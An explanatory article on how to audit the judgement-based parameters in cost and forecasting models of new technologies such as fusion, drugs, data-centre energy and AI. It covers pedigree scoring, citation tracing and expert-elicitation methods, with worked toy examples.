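# Auditing the guessed parameters in quantitative models of emerging technologies

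## What a guessed parameter is and why models of new technologies need them

A quantitative model is a set of equations that turns input numbers into an output number. Governments, companies and researchers build such models to estimate things that nobody can observe yet, such as what electricity from a new kind of power plant will cost, how much a company will spend to get one new drug approved, or when an AI system of a given ability might arrive. The input numbers that the modeller fixes before running the calculation are called parameters. Most parameters for an old technology come from records, but for a new one the records often don't exist, so somebody supplies a number based on judgement. That number appears in the same table as the measured ones and goes through the same arithmetic, so a reader of the final figure can't tell how much of it is evidence and how much is opinion.

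A guessed parameter is a number in a model that rests mainly on someone's judgement, not on measurement or a statistical fit. The guess may be a good one, for example when an engineer who has built ten plants estimates the cost of the eleventh. But nobody can check it by repeating a measurement, because there was none. Auditing a model's guesses means finding them, examining what supports them, testing how much the result depends on them, and scoring them once the true values are known.

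### Measured, fitted, borrowed and guessed values

Modellers have only a few sources for a parameter's value. *Validation of population-based disease simulation models* (Kopec, Finès and colleagues, 2010) lists five for models that simulate disease in whole populations: expert opinion, published estimates, analysis of existing data, collection of new data, and calibration, which means adjusting a parameter until the model's output matches something already known.

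An audit needs to distinguish only four kinds of value: measured, fitted, borrowed and guessed. Last year's average solar panel price is a measured value because somebody recorded it directly. The learning rate of panels, meaning the percentage by which their unit cost falls each time cumulative production doubles, is a fitted value because an analyst estimates it by fitting a curve to decades of prices and production totals. If a modeller uses that rate for a new type of battery, it is a borrowed value. If the modeller then raises the rate because the battery looks simpler to make and its costs will probably fall a bit faster than panel costs did, the adjusted rate is a guessed value.

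Values that look fitted or borrowed often depend on a judgement. *What do I make of your Latinorum?* (Saltelli, Guimarães Pereira and colleagues, 2012) describes the formula that banks used to price bundles of mortgages before the 2008 financial crisis. The formula needed a correlation between one mortgage's default and another's, which analysts estimated from historical data. But the data covered only a short period of rising house prices. Using that correlation for later years meant guessing that those conditions would continue, and this guess was not listed among the inputs.

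One example of a borrowed value comes from the Netherlands, where a public health institute calculated that overhead power lines add 0.4 to 0.5 cases of childhood leukaemia a year to a national total of about 110. A later review found 35 assumptions in the calculation. The most problematic were in numbers the institute had taken from other disciplines, such as the relative risks from pooled epidemiological studies.

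*Pharmacogenetic testing for adverse drug reaction prevention*, a review of economic studies of genetic tests, uses a ranking of data sources that puts expert opinion sixth and last, below reports on single patients. Kopec and colleagues, however, accept expert opinion as a legitimate source if the modellers justify using it and report how many experts they asked, in what field, with what questions, and how they turned the answers into a number. I don't think these positions conflict, because the ranking matters when modellers have a choice of sources, and with a new technology they often don't.

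### Why the data run out where the model needs them

Fusion power is an extreme example. In *Too cheap to meter?*, Böhnlein, Böse and colleagues (2026) collected 590 data entries on the cost and performance of future fusion plants from 56 studies published between 1975 and 2024. Every parameter in that literature is, in their words, "hypothetical rather than observed", because no commercial fusion plant exists. Nobody can measure a learning rate for fusion either, since that requires a series of plants.

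The researchers could work out the learning rate that the published guesses imply. For designs that hold the hot fuel in place with magnets, the studies' estimates average $12,592 per kilowatt for the first plant and $6,086 for the tenth. Going from one plant to ten is about 3.3 doublings, so the learning rate x has to satisfy 12,592 × (1 − x)^3.3 = 6,086, which makes x just under 20%. The researchers' full simulation, which draws costs at random from distributions based on the published figures, gives an average of 19.5%. It gives 20.7% and 30% for two other families of design, but the literature had no first-plant cost for either, so the researchers guessed them by adding 50% and 30% respectively to the figure for magnetic designs.

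Nuclear fission plants, the nearest technology with a track record, have shown learning rates of 2 to 15%, and in some cases their costs rose. Böhnlein and colleagues conclude that the implied fusion rates are infeasible, which seems a little strong. The comparison is good evidence that the rates are optimistic, but choosing fission as the yardstick is also a judgement. A fusion developer could reply that small factory-built machines should get cheaper faster than large reactors built on site.

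Investors and ministries mostly want to know what a technology will cost once it is produced at scale, but only production at scale would provide the data. Modellers of direct air capture (machines that remove carbon dioxide from the open air) handle this in different ways. *Assessment of the Potential of Electrochemical Steps in Direct Air Capture* warns that learning rates can mislead for emerging technologies, and for two electrochemical processes it instead borrows equipment costs from redox flow and lithium-ion batteries. *The Potential and Cost of Carbon Dioxide Removal Using Direct Air Capture* assigns a learning rate to each component and arrives at 9.7% for the whole machine. It gives the highest rates to the adsorbent (the material that captures the gas) and the structure that exposes it to the air, because they are new. There is some logic to this, since new components have more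 room for improvement, but it also gives the most favourable rates to the components with the shortest record.

In medicine, the gap is often between what a trial measured and what the buyer needs to know. Regulators may license a cancer drug on evidence that it delays tumour growth, while a health service deciding whether to pay for it needs to know how much longer patients live. Bojke, Soares and colleagues (2021), in *Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making*, cite a review in which 23 of 25 company submissions to NICE, the body that assesses treatments for the health service in England, relied on expert judgement somewhere. They expect the need for expert judgement to grow as agencies assess products closer to launch.

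A spreadsheet model needs a value for every input, which puts pressure on the modeller to guess the missing ones. Saltelli and colleagues quote the economist John Kay on the British transport ministry's scheme for assessing projects, which required values of time for 13 activities in the year 2053. Kay said of the method, "If necessary, you put a finger in the air."

### Three small models

Three toy models, one each for energy, drugs and AI, show how guesses enter a calculation. They use round, illustrative numbers and are not forecasts.

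The energy model is the learning-rate formula that the fusion example used:

future cost = present cost × (1 − learning rate)^d

Here d is the number of times cumulative production doubles. If a device costs $1,000 today and cumulative production rises a hundredfold, d is about 6.64, because 2^6.64 is about 100. With a learning rate of 10%, the cost falls to 1,000 × 0.9^6.64, or about $497. With 20%, it falls to about $227. Both rates would look reasonable in a table of assumptions, but the second gives less than half the cost of the first.

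The drug model gives the cost of one approval. A candidate drug goes through three phases of human trials and then a regulator's review, and most candidates fail on the way, so the successful drug has to carry the cost of the failures:

cost per approval = sum over the phases of (cost of the phase ÷ chance of approval from the start of that phase)

Suppose the phases cost $10 million, $30 million and $150 million per candidate, candidates pass them with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.6, and the regulator approves 90% of those that pass all three.

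| Phase | Cost per candidate | Chance of approval from the start of the phase | Cost per approval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | $10m | 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.081 | $123m |
| 2 | $30m | 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.162 | $185m |
| 3 | $150m | 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 | $278m |
| Total | $190m | | $586m |

A company needs a little over twelve candidates in phase 1 for each approval, so a $10 million trial costs $123 million per approval. About two thirds of the model's total cost per approval is spent on candidates that fail. The model leaves out the cost of capital, a yearly rate that accounts for the wait between spending money and earning it back. Over a decade of trials, this is a large omission.

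The AI model estimates how long it will take to reach a target system. It measures progress in effective compute, which is the computation used to train an AI system multiplied by gains in the efficiency of its algorithms. For example, ten times the computation with algorithms ten times as efficient gives a hundred times the effective compute, or two factors of ten.

years to target = factors of ten still needed × years per factor of ten

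If the target system needs twelve more factors of ten in effective compute and each takes 1.8 years, the wait is 12 × 1.8 = 21.6 years. An analyst can fit the 1.8 to past training runs, at least roughly (it corresponds to effective compute growing about 3.6-fold a year). The twelve is a guess, because nobody has built the target system. The formula also assumes a constant pace. This is a structural assumption, meaning a choice about a model's equations rather than the numbers put into them.

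### Point estimates, ranges and coverage

The drug and AI calculations use point estimates, which give a single value for each uncertain quantity. A more candid modeller gives a 90% range, from the 5th to the 95th percentile, which should contain the true value nine times in ten. If the learning rate in the energy model has a 90% range of 10% to 20%, and production is certain to rise a hundredfold, the 90% range for the future cost is $227 to $497.

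A range can be wrong too, but one miss is weak evidence against a forecaster, since even a well-calibrated forecaster's 90% ranges miss about one time in ten. An auditor can instead check coverage, the share of stated ranges that include the true value. Out of forty 90% ranges, about 36 should contain the true value. If only 22 do, coverage is 55% and the forecaster was much too confident. Measuring coverage takes many guesses with known outcomes, and for new technologies the outcomes can be decades away.

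### Where the idea of auditing assumptions came from

People audited models in this way before the practice had a name. In *A technical appraisal of the IIASA energy scenarios*, Keepin (1984) examined a well-known study of the world's energy future by the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis. He found that several of its main results were already in the input data and passed through the computer models unchanged. The supply projections were also highly sensitive to small changes in the inputs, although the study had presented them as robust. Keepin concluded that the study rested on opinion. The institute's modellers objected that he had dealt only with the quantitative part of a broader study.

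The general theory came from Silvio Funtowicz and Jerome Ravetz, whose 1990 book dealt with uncertainty and quality in the science that governments rely on. They argued that statistics handles only part of the problem. In *Assessing and Communicating Data Quality in Policy-Relevant Research*, Costanza, Funtowicz and Ravetz (1992) explain that a narrow range around a number can be far from the truth, just as a marksman with a faulty sight can land shots close together but well away from the bullseye. They therefore proposed reporting, next to a number's spread, a grade for how well supported it is, derived from a score called its pedigree.

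Saltelli, Funtowicz and colleagues turned this into a checklist in 2012 and called it sensitivity auditing. The name extends "sensitivity analysis", which means finding which uncertain inputs contribute most to the uncertainty in a model's output. *When All Models Are Wrong*, in Issues in Science and Technology, compares sensitivity auditing to a tax audit because it comes after the developers have finished, when someone wants to use the model for a decision, and because it helps keep the people who run the numbers honest. The checklist's seven rules are given below in plain words, adapted from *Sensitivity auditing* (Lo Piano, Sheikholeslami and colleagues, 2023).

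1. Check that the mathematics is there to inform and not to impress. Large models discourage criticism and may add little. Lo Piano, Sheikholeslami and colleagues (2022), in *Unpacking the modelling process via sensitivity auditing*, point out that a simple regression on irrigated area comes close to the water-use estimates of elaborate global models.
2. Hunt for assumptions, especially the ones that nobody wrote down.
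3. Check whether anyone has shrunk or inflated the uncertainty of the inputs to get a convenient result. Funtowicz and Ravetz called the shrinking "garbage in, garbage out". Too many digits in the answer are a common sign of it.
4. Find the assumptions that sway the result before a critic does. Nicholas Stern's review of the economics of climate change got its sensitivity analysis only after the economist William Nordhaus had attacked its discount factors, according to Issues in Science and Technology.
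5. Be transparent, so that outsiders can follow the analysis and, if possible, repeat it.
6. Do the right sums, and not just the sums right: check that the model answers the question that matters, including to the people who stand to lose.
7. Do a thorough uncertainty and sensitivity analysis, with all the uncertain inputs varying at once.

The 2012 version of rule 7 instead emphasized focusing the analysis on the one key question the model is supposed to answer. Guidelines from Europe's science academies (2019) and the European Commission (2021) recommend the checklist.

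Auditing guessed parameters can be misused. Anyone who dislikes a conclusion can find an assumption to attack, and industries have demanded more certainty to delay regulation of tobacco and beryllium. Saltelli and colleagues acknowledge this, and their rule 3 covers exaggerated as well as hidden uncertainty. But their rules mostly prompt questions and don't determine how much a doubtful assumption matters. A guessed parameter may still be accurate, and a better estimate might not change the decision.

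An auditor can start by listing and grading the parameters, then check how each judgement was made, look for guesses inside the equations, and vary the parameters one at a time and all together. The next steps are to compare past guesses about energy, drugs and AI with what happened, publish the model's guesses for others to check, and decide what to research next and how far to rely on the model.

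## Listing every parameter and grading the support behind it

An audit starts with a list of every number in the model. The write-up won't include them all, because modellers describe the numbers they think of as inputs, and the spreadsheet may also contain growth rates typed into formulas and software defaults. So the auditor reads the write-up, code and spreadsheets together and makes a row for each number, recording its value, unit, source, the person who chose it and, if the modeller gave one, its range. Some modelling groups publish such a list as a register of assumptions.

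Suppose a modeller adds a minimum cost and a growth limit to the small energy model, which then runs for 15 years. The device's cost can't fall below the minimum, however many the industry makes, and the growth limit is the fastest yearly rise in production that the industry could manage. With made-up numbers, the inventory might look like this.

| Parameter | Value | Range | Stated source | Where the trail ends |
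| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Present cost | $1,000 per device | none | supplier invoices | a measurement |
| Learning rate | 15% per doubling | 10–20% | study of a similar device | a fitted value for that device, which the modeller rounded up |
| Minimum cost | $300 per device | $200–400 | "engineering estimate" | one engineer's opinion |
| Growth limit | 36% a year | 20–50% | industry report | a figure with no derivation |
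| Change in material prices | 0% a year | none | none | no such term in the formula |

The bottom row records a quantity the modeller left out. Leaving a quantity out has the same effect as fixing it, usually at zero. The small drug model has no cost of capital, which is the same as setting it to 0%. These rows are the hardest to fill in because the model has no cell for the missing quantity. Comparing the model with others of the same thing is probably the best way to spot them. For example, some estimates of the world's data-centre electricity use include Bitcoin mining and others don't.

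*TokWatt* (Bahi, 2026) compiles 134 published estimates, from 13 sources, of the electricity that one use of an AI system consumes. Each row gives the value as published, its conversion to watt-hours (Wh), any range, the method, where the number appears in the source, and which equipment the estimate counts. The equipment column matters because two correct numbers can otherwise look inconsistent. Google measured 0.24 Wh for a typical text prompt, but 0.10 Wh when it counted only the chips doing the work. When a source contradicts itself, Bahi records this in a notes field instead of silently picking one of the values.

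The list also shows how much of the evidence is independent. One modelling study supplies 91 of the 134 rows, including 9 of the 10 behind the figure for a "reasoning" answer, where the AI system works through a problem at length before replying. Only 22 rows are direct measurements.

### Following a citation to its end

A citation next to a number shows only that someone else has used it. The auditor therefore looks for the number in the cited work and checks whether that work measured it, calculated it or took it from another source. If it came from another source, the auditor checks that source in the same way.

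*Sources of data center energy estimates* (2022), by Mytton and Ashtine, lists the sources behind estimates across a whole field. They collected 46 English-language publications from 2007 to 2021 that made original estimates of the electricity use of all data centres in a country, a region or the world. The publications contained 258 estimates. For each publication, Mytton and Ashtine listed the sources for five components (servers, storage, networks, buildings and cooling, and market data such as server sales), which gave 676 entries. They marked sources that had dead web links, couldn't be found, were cited too vaguely to identify, or relied on private data. They didn't trace the sources' own sources.

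Of the sources, 31% were peer-reviewed publications and 38% were reports, mostly from industry. Another 11% were dead links, and 10% were citations too vague to follow. Of the 46 publications, 43% relied on IDC, a market research firm that sells its data, and 30% on the network equipment maker Cisco, which redirects old links to its newest release. The agreement among three highly cited studies is weaker evidence than it appears, because all three used IDC's data, and one cited another, which had cited the third.

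Some citations lead back to opinion after a step or two. A 2007 report commissioned by the US Congress cited "personal communication with experts" for the electricity use of storage and networks. For servers, it cited an earlier study by Jonathan Koomey, who had measurements and manufacturers' figures for some machines and, for the rest, multiplied the maximum or rated power by factors "from industry experience". That may have been the best anyone could do in 2007, but a reader who saw only the citation would think the number was a measurement.

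The most widely repeated forecast in the collection has a longer history. In 2013 Corcoran and Andrae started from another of Koomey's estimates and raised its growth rate for 2011 and 2012 from 8% to 12% a year, reasoning that new cloud services would increase use. They then projected consumption to 2017 at 7.5%, 14% or 20% a year, which multiplies it by 1.4, 1.9 or 2.5 over five years. Corcoran and Andrae listed what they considered in choosing the rates but didn't show the calculation.

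Andrae and Edler adapted these scenarios in 2015 and extended them to 2030. They also capped efficiency gains at 5% a year from 2022, citing online magazine articles about the slowing progress of computer chips. They didn't explain why they chose 5%. At 5% a year, the electricity needed for a given amount of traffic falls to 66% of its starting level in eight years. At 10% it falls to 43%, which would cut the forecast by about a third. Their highest figure for 2030 was 8,253 terawatt-hours (TWh). The world's data centres were using roughly 200 TWh a year at the time of the forecast. The Shift Project, a French think tank, used the method in 2019, and many newspapers reported the results.

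Some parameters can be traced to measurements. In 2022 Ireland's statistics office began publishing data centres' metered electricity consumption, which rose from 1.2 TWh in 2015 to 3.0 TWh in 2020.

### What became of the data-centre forecasts

The 8,253 TWh figure for 2030 is already out of reach. *AI's energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions* (Eco-Business) reports that the International Energy Agency (IEA) puts consumption at 485 TWh in 2025 and projects 950 TWh for 2030. To reach 8,253 TWh, consumption would have to grow about 76% a year for five years. It grew 17% in 2025, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*.

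Well-documented forecasts were not always accurate. Masanet and colleagues (2020), whom Mytton and Ashtine praise for publishing the data behind their estimates, projected that the world's data centres would use 209.6 TWh in 2023. A table in Mytton's *How much energy do data centers use?* gives the IEA's later estimate for 2022 as 240 to 340 TWh, which is already above the projection for 2023, although the two may not count quite the same equipment. In Mytton's slides for *Sources of data center energy estimates*, the median of the estimates for 2030, leaving out the few above 2,000 TWh, is 848 TWh. This is fairly close to the IEA's current projection, even though many of the estimates behind the median have poor sources.

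By tracing sources, an auditor can learn which numbers nobody can check, but not which are wrong or in which direction. Tracing can also explain why forecasts differ so much. IEA 4E's *Data Centre Energy Use*, a 2025 review by George Kamiya and Vlad Coroamă, found projections for 2030 that differed by a factor of almost 40. In *Extrapolation of data center energy estimates*, Mytton complains that one old paper's bad estimates were still circulating as it reached 600 citations.

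### Two longer chains

Luccioni, Gamazaychikov and colleagues (2025), in *Misinformation by Omission*, traced the claim that a ChatGPT request uses about 3 Wh. In 2023 John Hennessy, chairman of Google's parent company, told Reuters that an exchange with a language model probably cost ten times as much as a keyword search. Google had said in a 2009 blog post that one search used 0.3 Wh, and someone multiplied that figure by ten. Hennessy had no connection with OpenAI, which runs ChatGPT, and he may have meant money, not electricity. Of 100 news articles the researchers examined, 53 repeated the 3 Wh figure or the tenfold comparison.

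Bahi's inventory lists 0.34 Wh for a short chat answer, with a range of 0.16 to 0.99, so 3 Wh is about nine times too high for that task on recent systems. An estimate of 3 Wh is more reasonable for a reasoning answer, which the inventory lists at 4.7 Wh.

Luccioni and colleagues traced a few claims by hand. *Widely cited global irrigation statistics lack empirical support* (Puy, Linga and colleagues, 2025) follows two through the literature: that irrigation produces 40% of the world's crops, and that it takes 70% of the fresh water people withdraw. The researchers collected 3,693 documents that made either claim or were cited for it, and mapped who cited whom. About 60% of the citation paths for the water claim, and 80% for the food claim, ended in a document that had no data or didn't contain the number. Only about 1.5% of the cited documents offered original data.

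The earliest primary source Puy and colleagues found for the 40% figure was a projection of how much of the world's *grain* would have to come from irrigated land in the year 2000. Along 9% of the citation paths, a hedged claim ("up to 40%") became a definite one with no new evidence, and along about 8% the reverse happened. When they recalculated irrigation's shares from the available data, they got 18–50% for the main grains and 45–90% for water. CLM4.5, a computer model of the land surface, uses the 70% figure as an input, so anyone auditing that model would find a citation for it and might well stop looking.

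### NUSAP and the pedigree matrix

Once the auditor knows where each number comes from, they grade it. In Funtowicz and Ravetz's NUSAP scheme, an analyst reports five things about a quantity: numeral, unit, spread, assessment and pedigree. The numeral is the value, and the spread is its range. The assessment is an overall judgement of reliability, and the pedigree is a set of scores for how people arrived at the number.

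Lo Piano (2022), in *Understanding the modelling process and model use*, reproduces two entries from Funtowicz and Ravetz's 1990 book, both from a calculation of how radioactive material reaches people through cow's milk. The first gives the decay constant of caesium-137 as 0.023 per year, with a high assessment and a pedigree of (4, 4, 4), the best possible. The second gives average milk consumption in Britain as 150 ± 50 litres per person per year, with a medium assessment and a pedigree of (2, 2, 2).

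The original criteria included how far colleagues agree, on a scale that ran from "all but cranks" down to "no opinion". Later users changed the criteria to suit their subject. Van der Sluijs, Risbey and colleagues (2002), in *Uncertainty management in complex models*, used five for an energy model, each with a score from 0 to 4:

| Score | Proxy: is this the quantity the model needs? | Empirical basis | Theory | Method | Validation |
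| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | exactly | many direct measurements | well established | best available practice | against independent measurements of the same thing |
| 3 | a close match | a few direct measurements | accepted but partial | reliable and in common use | against independent measurements of something closely related |
| 2 | well correlated | derived from a model or other data | partial, with limited consensus | acceptable, with limited consensus | against measurements that aren't independent |
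| 1 | weakly correlated | educated guess or rule of thumb | preliminary | preliminary, of unknown reliability | weak or indirect |
| 0 | no clear relation | crude speculation | crude speculation | no visible rigour | none |

An educated guess gets a 1 for empirical basis, but it can score higher in the other columns, for example if good theory limits the possible values.

Experts, preferably several, do the scoring. The usual way to combine their scores is to average over the criteria and the scorers and divide by 4, which gives a strength between 0 and 1. This treats all the criteria as equally important, which they may not be. The auditor should keep the separate scores, since an unvalidated number needs different work from one that measures the wrong thing.

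According to Lo Piano, analysts who calculate the environmental footprint of products sometimes turn pedigree scores into multipliers that widen a number's range, so weaker support gives a larger spread. This usefully carries the doubt through to the result. But the size of the multiplier is one more guess, and spread and support are no longer kept separate, as they are in NUSAP.

### Scoring three parameters and plotting them

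The learning rate, one of the three doubtful numbers in the energy inventory, might score 9 out of 20, a strength of 0.45. It gets 2 for proxy and 2 for empirical basis because it comes from data on a similar device, 2 for theory because analysts agree that costs tend to fall with production but not on why, 2 for method, and 1 for validation because the only check is indirect.

The engineer estimated the minimum cost by adding up today's material costs and applying a rule of thumb. This estimate scores 2 for proxy, 1 for empirical basis, 2 for theory, 1 for method and 0 for validation, for a strength of 0.30. The growth limit comes from a report that gives no derivation for it. It scores 0 for validation and 1 on everything else, for a strength of 0.20.

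Weak support only matters if the result depends on the number. With the central values, the device costs about $340 after 15 years, since growth of 36% a year multiplies production about a hundredfold. Moving one parameter at a time to the ends of its range is a crude test of influence, but it will do for three numbers:

| Parameter | Strength | Future cost across its range | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
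| Growth limit | 0.20 | $300–$527 | $227 |
| Learning rate | 0.45 | $300–$497 | $197 |
| Minimum cost | 0.30 | $340–$400 | $60 |

NUSAP's diagnostic diagram plots influence upwards and weakness to the right, so that the most worrying numbers are at the top right:

```
Difference
in cost
 $250 |
      |                                        x growth limit
 $200 |                           x learning rate
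      |
 $150 |
      |
 $100 |
      |
  $50 |                                   x minimum cost
      |
   $0 +--------------------------------------------------
      1.0                      0.5                    0.0
      strong               Strength                  weak
```

The growth limit is the first thing to work on, and a reader of the write-up might not notice it. The learning rate matters almost as much but has better support. The effect of the minimum cost depends on the other values. With a learning rate of 15%, moving the minimum from $200 to $400 changes the result by only $60. With a learning rate of 20%, the cost without a minimum would be $227, so the same move raises the result by $173, to $400.

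### What NUSAP found in real energy models

Van der Sluijs and colleagues tried the method on TIMER, a Dutch model of the world's energy system that the UN's climate panel had used for its emission scenarios. The team first varied TIMER's 300 input variables between 50% and 150% of their default values and found that about a third noticeably affected projected carbon dioxide emissions. They then chose 39 parameters that the results were sensitive to or that one of TIMER's modellers had named as key uncertainties, and grouped them on 18 cards.

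Nineteen experts met for two days in June 2001 in the Dutch town of Loosdrecht. In three groups, they discussed the strengths and weaknesses of the parameters on each card, and then each expert wrote down their own scores.

Three parameters were close to what the team called the danger zone, where influence is high and support is weak: the size of the shift between sectors as economies grow, the population scenario, and the rate at which energy efficiency improves without any push from prices. The learning rates for solar and wind power were in the middle of the diagram, with moderate influence and weak to moderate support. Van der Sluijs and colleagues also warned against ignoring weak parameters that seem to have little influence, because a poorly understood parameter may have the wrong role in the model's equations and might matter more if it were modeled better.

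The influence results in this diagram are somewhat suspect because the team gave every variable the same range of plus or minus 50%, even though the world's population is less uncertain than the future cost of solar power. Equal ranges probably place population too high on the diagram and may place the learning rates too low. They don't affect the pedigree scores.

Pye, Li and colleagues (2018) applied NUSAP to ESME, a model that British planners use to design low-carbon energy systems. According to a summary by the ITRC, a British infrastructure research consortium, the assumptions about how much carbon capture Britain could build and how much bioenergy it could obtain were highly influential and had weaknesses in the knowledge behind them. This finding is more useful for an audit than TIMER's because both assumptions are guesses about how far a particular technology or resource can grow,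 like the growth limit in the small model, rather than broad drivers like population. A workshop by wholeSEM, a British energy-modelling consortium, also used ESME as its test case, on the grounds that modellers were largely ignoring this kind of uncertainty.

### Whether the scorers agree

Pedigree scores are judgements too, so an auditor could be replacing one set of opinions with another. The TIMER workshop gives mixed evidence on this. The three groups reached reasonably similar scores for some parameters, but for others people disagreed both within and between groups. Agreement was stronger, sometimes much stronger, within groups than between them, which van der Sluijs and colleagues attribute to the discussion. Scores that people give after discussing a parameter together are therefore not independent opinions.

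Lack of expertise doesn't explain all the disagreement either. The experts rated how far preferences or politics might have influenced each estimate, and in all three groups their ratings varied widely for the initial size of the world's gas resources. Specialists in energy systems disagreed among themselves, as did people who had rated their own competence highly. The team read such disagreement as a sign of ignorance about what lies behind the number. That is plausible, but it could equally mean that the scale's wording was unclear.

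Averaging also left most strengths between 0.3 and 0.6, so the diagram separated parameters well by influence but poorly by support. A difference of 0.1 between two parameters probably means nothing. As an alternative, the team charted the lowest and highest score for each parameter on every criterion, which keeps the disagreement visible. Everyone who replied to a survey afterwards found the workshop useful or very useful, but this is better evidence of a useful discussion than of accurate scores.

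Scorers could record their grades before and after the discussion, so that the auditor can see how much of the agreement came from talking. They should also give a reason for each grade. Much of the inventory needs no grading, because whether a link is dead or a report has no derivation is a matter of fact. Mytton and Ashtine admit that their reliability categories are partly subjective, and they criticised a study's method only where the gaps were obvious.

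## Checking how a judgement was obtained

The $300 minimum cost in the small energy model comes from one engineer's opinion. The engineer may have spent a week studying the supplier's drawings, or the modeller may have phoned and asked whether $300 sounded about right. To find out, the auditor asks five questions that cover most of the number's history.

1. Who gave the number, and do they gain if the technology looks good? The people who know a new technology best usually work on it. *Past speculations of the future*, a review of ways to forecast health technologies, cites an analysis of German and Austrian surveys from the 1990s. The experts who rated themselves most knowledgeable tended to be more optimistic than those who rated themselves a little lower.
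2. What evidence had they seen? *Comparison of Elicitation Approaches in Early Stage HTA* concerns an artificial thymus still in development. Nobody had published data on it, so the experts who judged it had only a brief overview to go on.
3. Did they give a range before a central value?
4. Did they know what the model would do with their answer? An engineer who knows that a project pays only below $350 may settle on $300 without meaning to mislead anyone.
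5. If several people answered, how did the modeller merge the answers? The group can talk until it agrees, which *Mathematically aggregating experts’ predictions of possible futures* describes as combining behaviourally, or an analyst can apply a formula.

### Anchoring and overconfidence

Anchoring means starting from a number one has just heard or thought of and adjusting too little from it. Suppose a modeller mentions that solar panels have a learning rate of 20% and then asks an expert to estimate the rate for a new battery. The expert thinks batteries are somewhat harder to make and says 17%. If the modeller had mentioned 5% for nuclear plants, the same expert might have said 9%.

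The order of the questions matters because the expert's own first answer can be an anchor too. Someone who has already said 15% tends to give a narrow range around it, perhaps 13% to 17%. If the modeller first asks how the rate could turn out very low, and then how it could turn out very high, the expert has to think of reasons for both before committing to a middle value.

Overconfident people give ranges that are too narrow, so the true value falls outside them more often than it should. For a British health model, *Health Opportunity Costs* asked for a best guess and an 80% range, because people are typically less overconfident with 80% ranges. An auditor should check that nobody later entered an 80% range in the model as a 90% range.

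Talking to other people seems to help experts judge their uncertainty. *Group elicitations yield more consistent, yet more uncertain experts* questioned experts on risks to New Zealand bays before and after a workshop, and concluded that the workshop had reduced overconfidence. A proposal for technology forecasting has technical specialists work in rounds with people who know about policy and how technologies spread. In a pilot study, forecasters who received briefings on policy, economic and social factors gave wider ranges than those who received none. Wider ranges are probably better, since experts' ranges are usually too narrow, but only questions with known answers can show whether they have become wide enough.

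### Testing an expert on known answers

To test an expert's calibration, the analyst writes questions, usually called seed questions, whose answers the analyst knows and the expert doesn't. The expert gives a 90% range for each, and the analyst calculates the coverage, which is the share of ranges that contain the true answer.

Suppose an expert answers ten questions and five of the ranges contain the answer. If the expert were well calibrated, each range would have a 90% chance of success, and the chance of five or fewer successes would be about 0.2%. So the auditor can be fairly sure that this expert's ranges are too narrow. Milder results are harder to read:

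| True answers inside the ranges, out of 10 | Chance that a well-calibrated expert does this badly or worse |
| --- | --- |
| 8 | 26% |
| 7 | 7% |
| 6 | 1.3% |
| 5 | 0.2% |

Ten questions will catch only gross overconfidence. An expert whose 90% ranges contain the true value only 70% of the time still has a 38% chance of getting eight or more right. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) discusses work by Bolger and Rowe, who put the number of judgements needed to detect a difference of 0.1 in calibration at 1,546, more than any panel of busy specialists will make.

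The questions also have to come from the expert's own field. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) describes an experiment in which Cooke and Goossens tested teachers and students at a technical training institution. The teachers did significantly better on technical questions, but the two groups did not differ significantly on general knowledge. A quiz about river lengths would therefore be a poor test of how well an engineer estimates battery costs.

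If a modeller has used a language model to supply a range, an auditor can give it the same test. But its training data may have included the answers, in which case its ranges would look accurate on the test and could still be poor for a number nobody knows. Quantities published after the language model's training ended make better questions, provided it can't search the web.

### Cooke's method

Roger Cooke, a mathematician who worked at Delft University of Technology, developed the Classical Model, a procedure that uses test questions to decide how much weight to give each expert's judgements.

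1. The analyst writes the target questions, whose answers the model needs, and a set of test questions, often ten or more, from the same field.
2. Each expert gives a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile for every question.
3. The analyst scores each expert's calibration on the test questions.
4. The analyst scores how informative each expert is, which depends on how narrow the ranges are compared with the whole span of plausible answers.
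5. Each expert's weight is the product of the two scores, and the final distribution is the weighted average of the experts' distributions.

For step 3, the three percentiles divide the possible answers into four bins. In the long run, 5% of true answers should fall below a well-calibrated expert's range, 45% in its lower half, 45% in its upper half and 5% above it. The analyst compares these expected shares, p, with the shares observed, s:

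mismatch = 2 × number of questions × sum over the bins of s × ln(s ÷ p)

The calibration score is the probability that a well-calibrated expert would show at least this much mismatch. The analyst calculates it from a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom.

Suppose the expert who got five out of ten had two answers below the range, two in the lower half, three in the upper half and three above. The mismatch is 10.6 and the score is 0.014. The score is higher than 0.2% because it also counts other kinds of mismatch, and because the curve is only approximate for ten questions. A colleague with five answers in the lower half, four in the upper half and one above the range has a mismatch of 1.5 and a score of 0.68. Even if the first expert's narrow ranges are twice as informative, the colleague gets about 24 times the weight, or 96% of the two experts' total.

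In the optimised version, the analyst also gives no weight to experts whose calibration falls below a cut-off. The analyst chooses the cut-off that gives the combined distribution the best score on the test questions.

### SHELF and IDEA

SHELF, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, combines experts' judgements through discussion instead of weights. A facilitator sends the experts a dossier of the evidence and trains them on a practice question. Each expert privately writes down the lowest and highest plausible values, then the median, then the quartiles. The facilitator shows everyone's answers to the group, and the experts explain their differences. The group then agrees on one distribution, which should represent what a rational and impartial observer would believe after hearing the discussion. The facilitator fits a curve to this distribution and shows the group what the curve implies,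 in case they want to change it.

IDEA stands for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". Each expert gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and then a percentage confidence that the range contains the true value. The analyst rescales the ranges to a common confidence level, such as 90%. The experts look at one another's anonymized answers, discuss them, and each give a second estimate in private. The analyst combines the second estimates by formula, weighting the experts equally or by their performance on test questions.

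If SHELF was used, the auditor should ask for the private judgements made before the discussion, because the agreed curve may mostly reflect the most senior person's view. IDEA keeps both rounds of judgements, so the auditor can see how far each person moved. In the TIMER workshop on pedigree scores, participants agreed more within groups than between them, and the same probably happens when groups judge probabilities.

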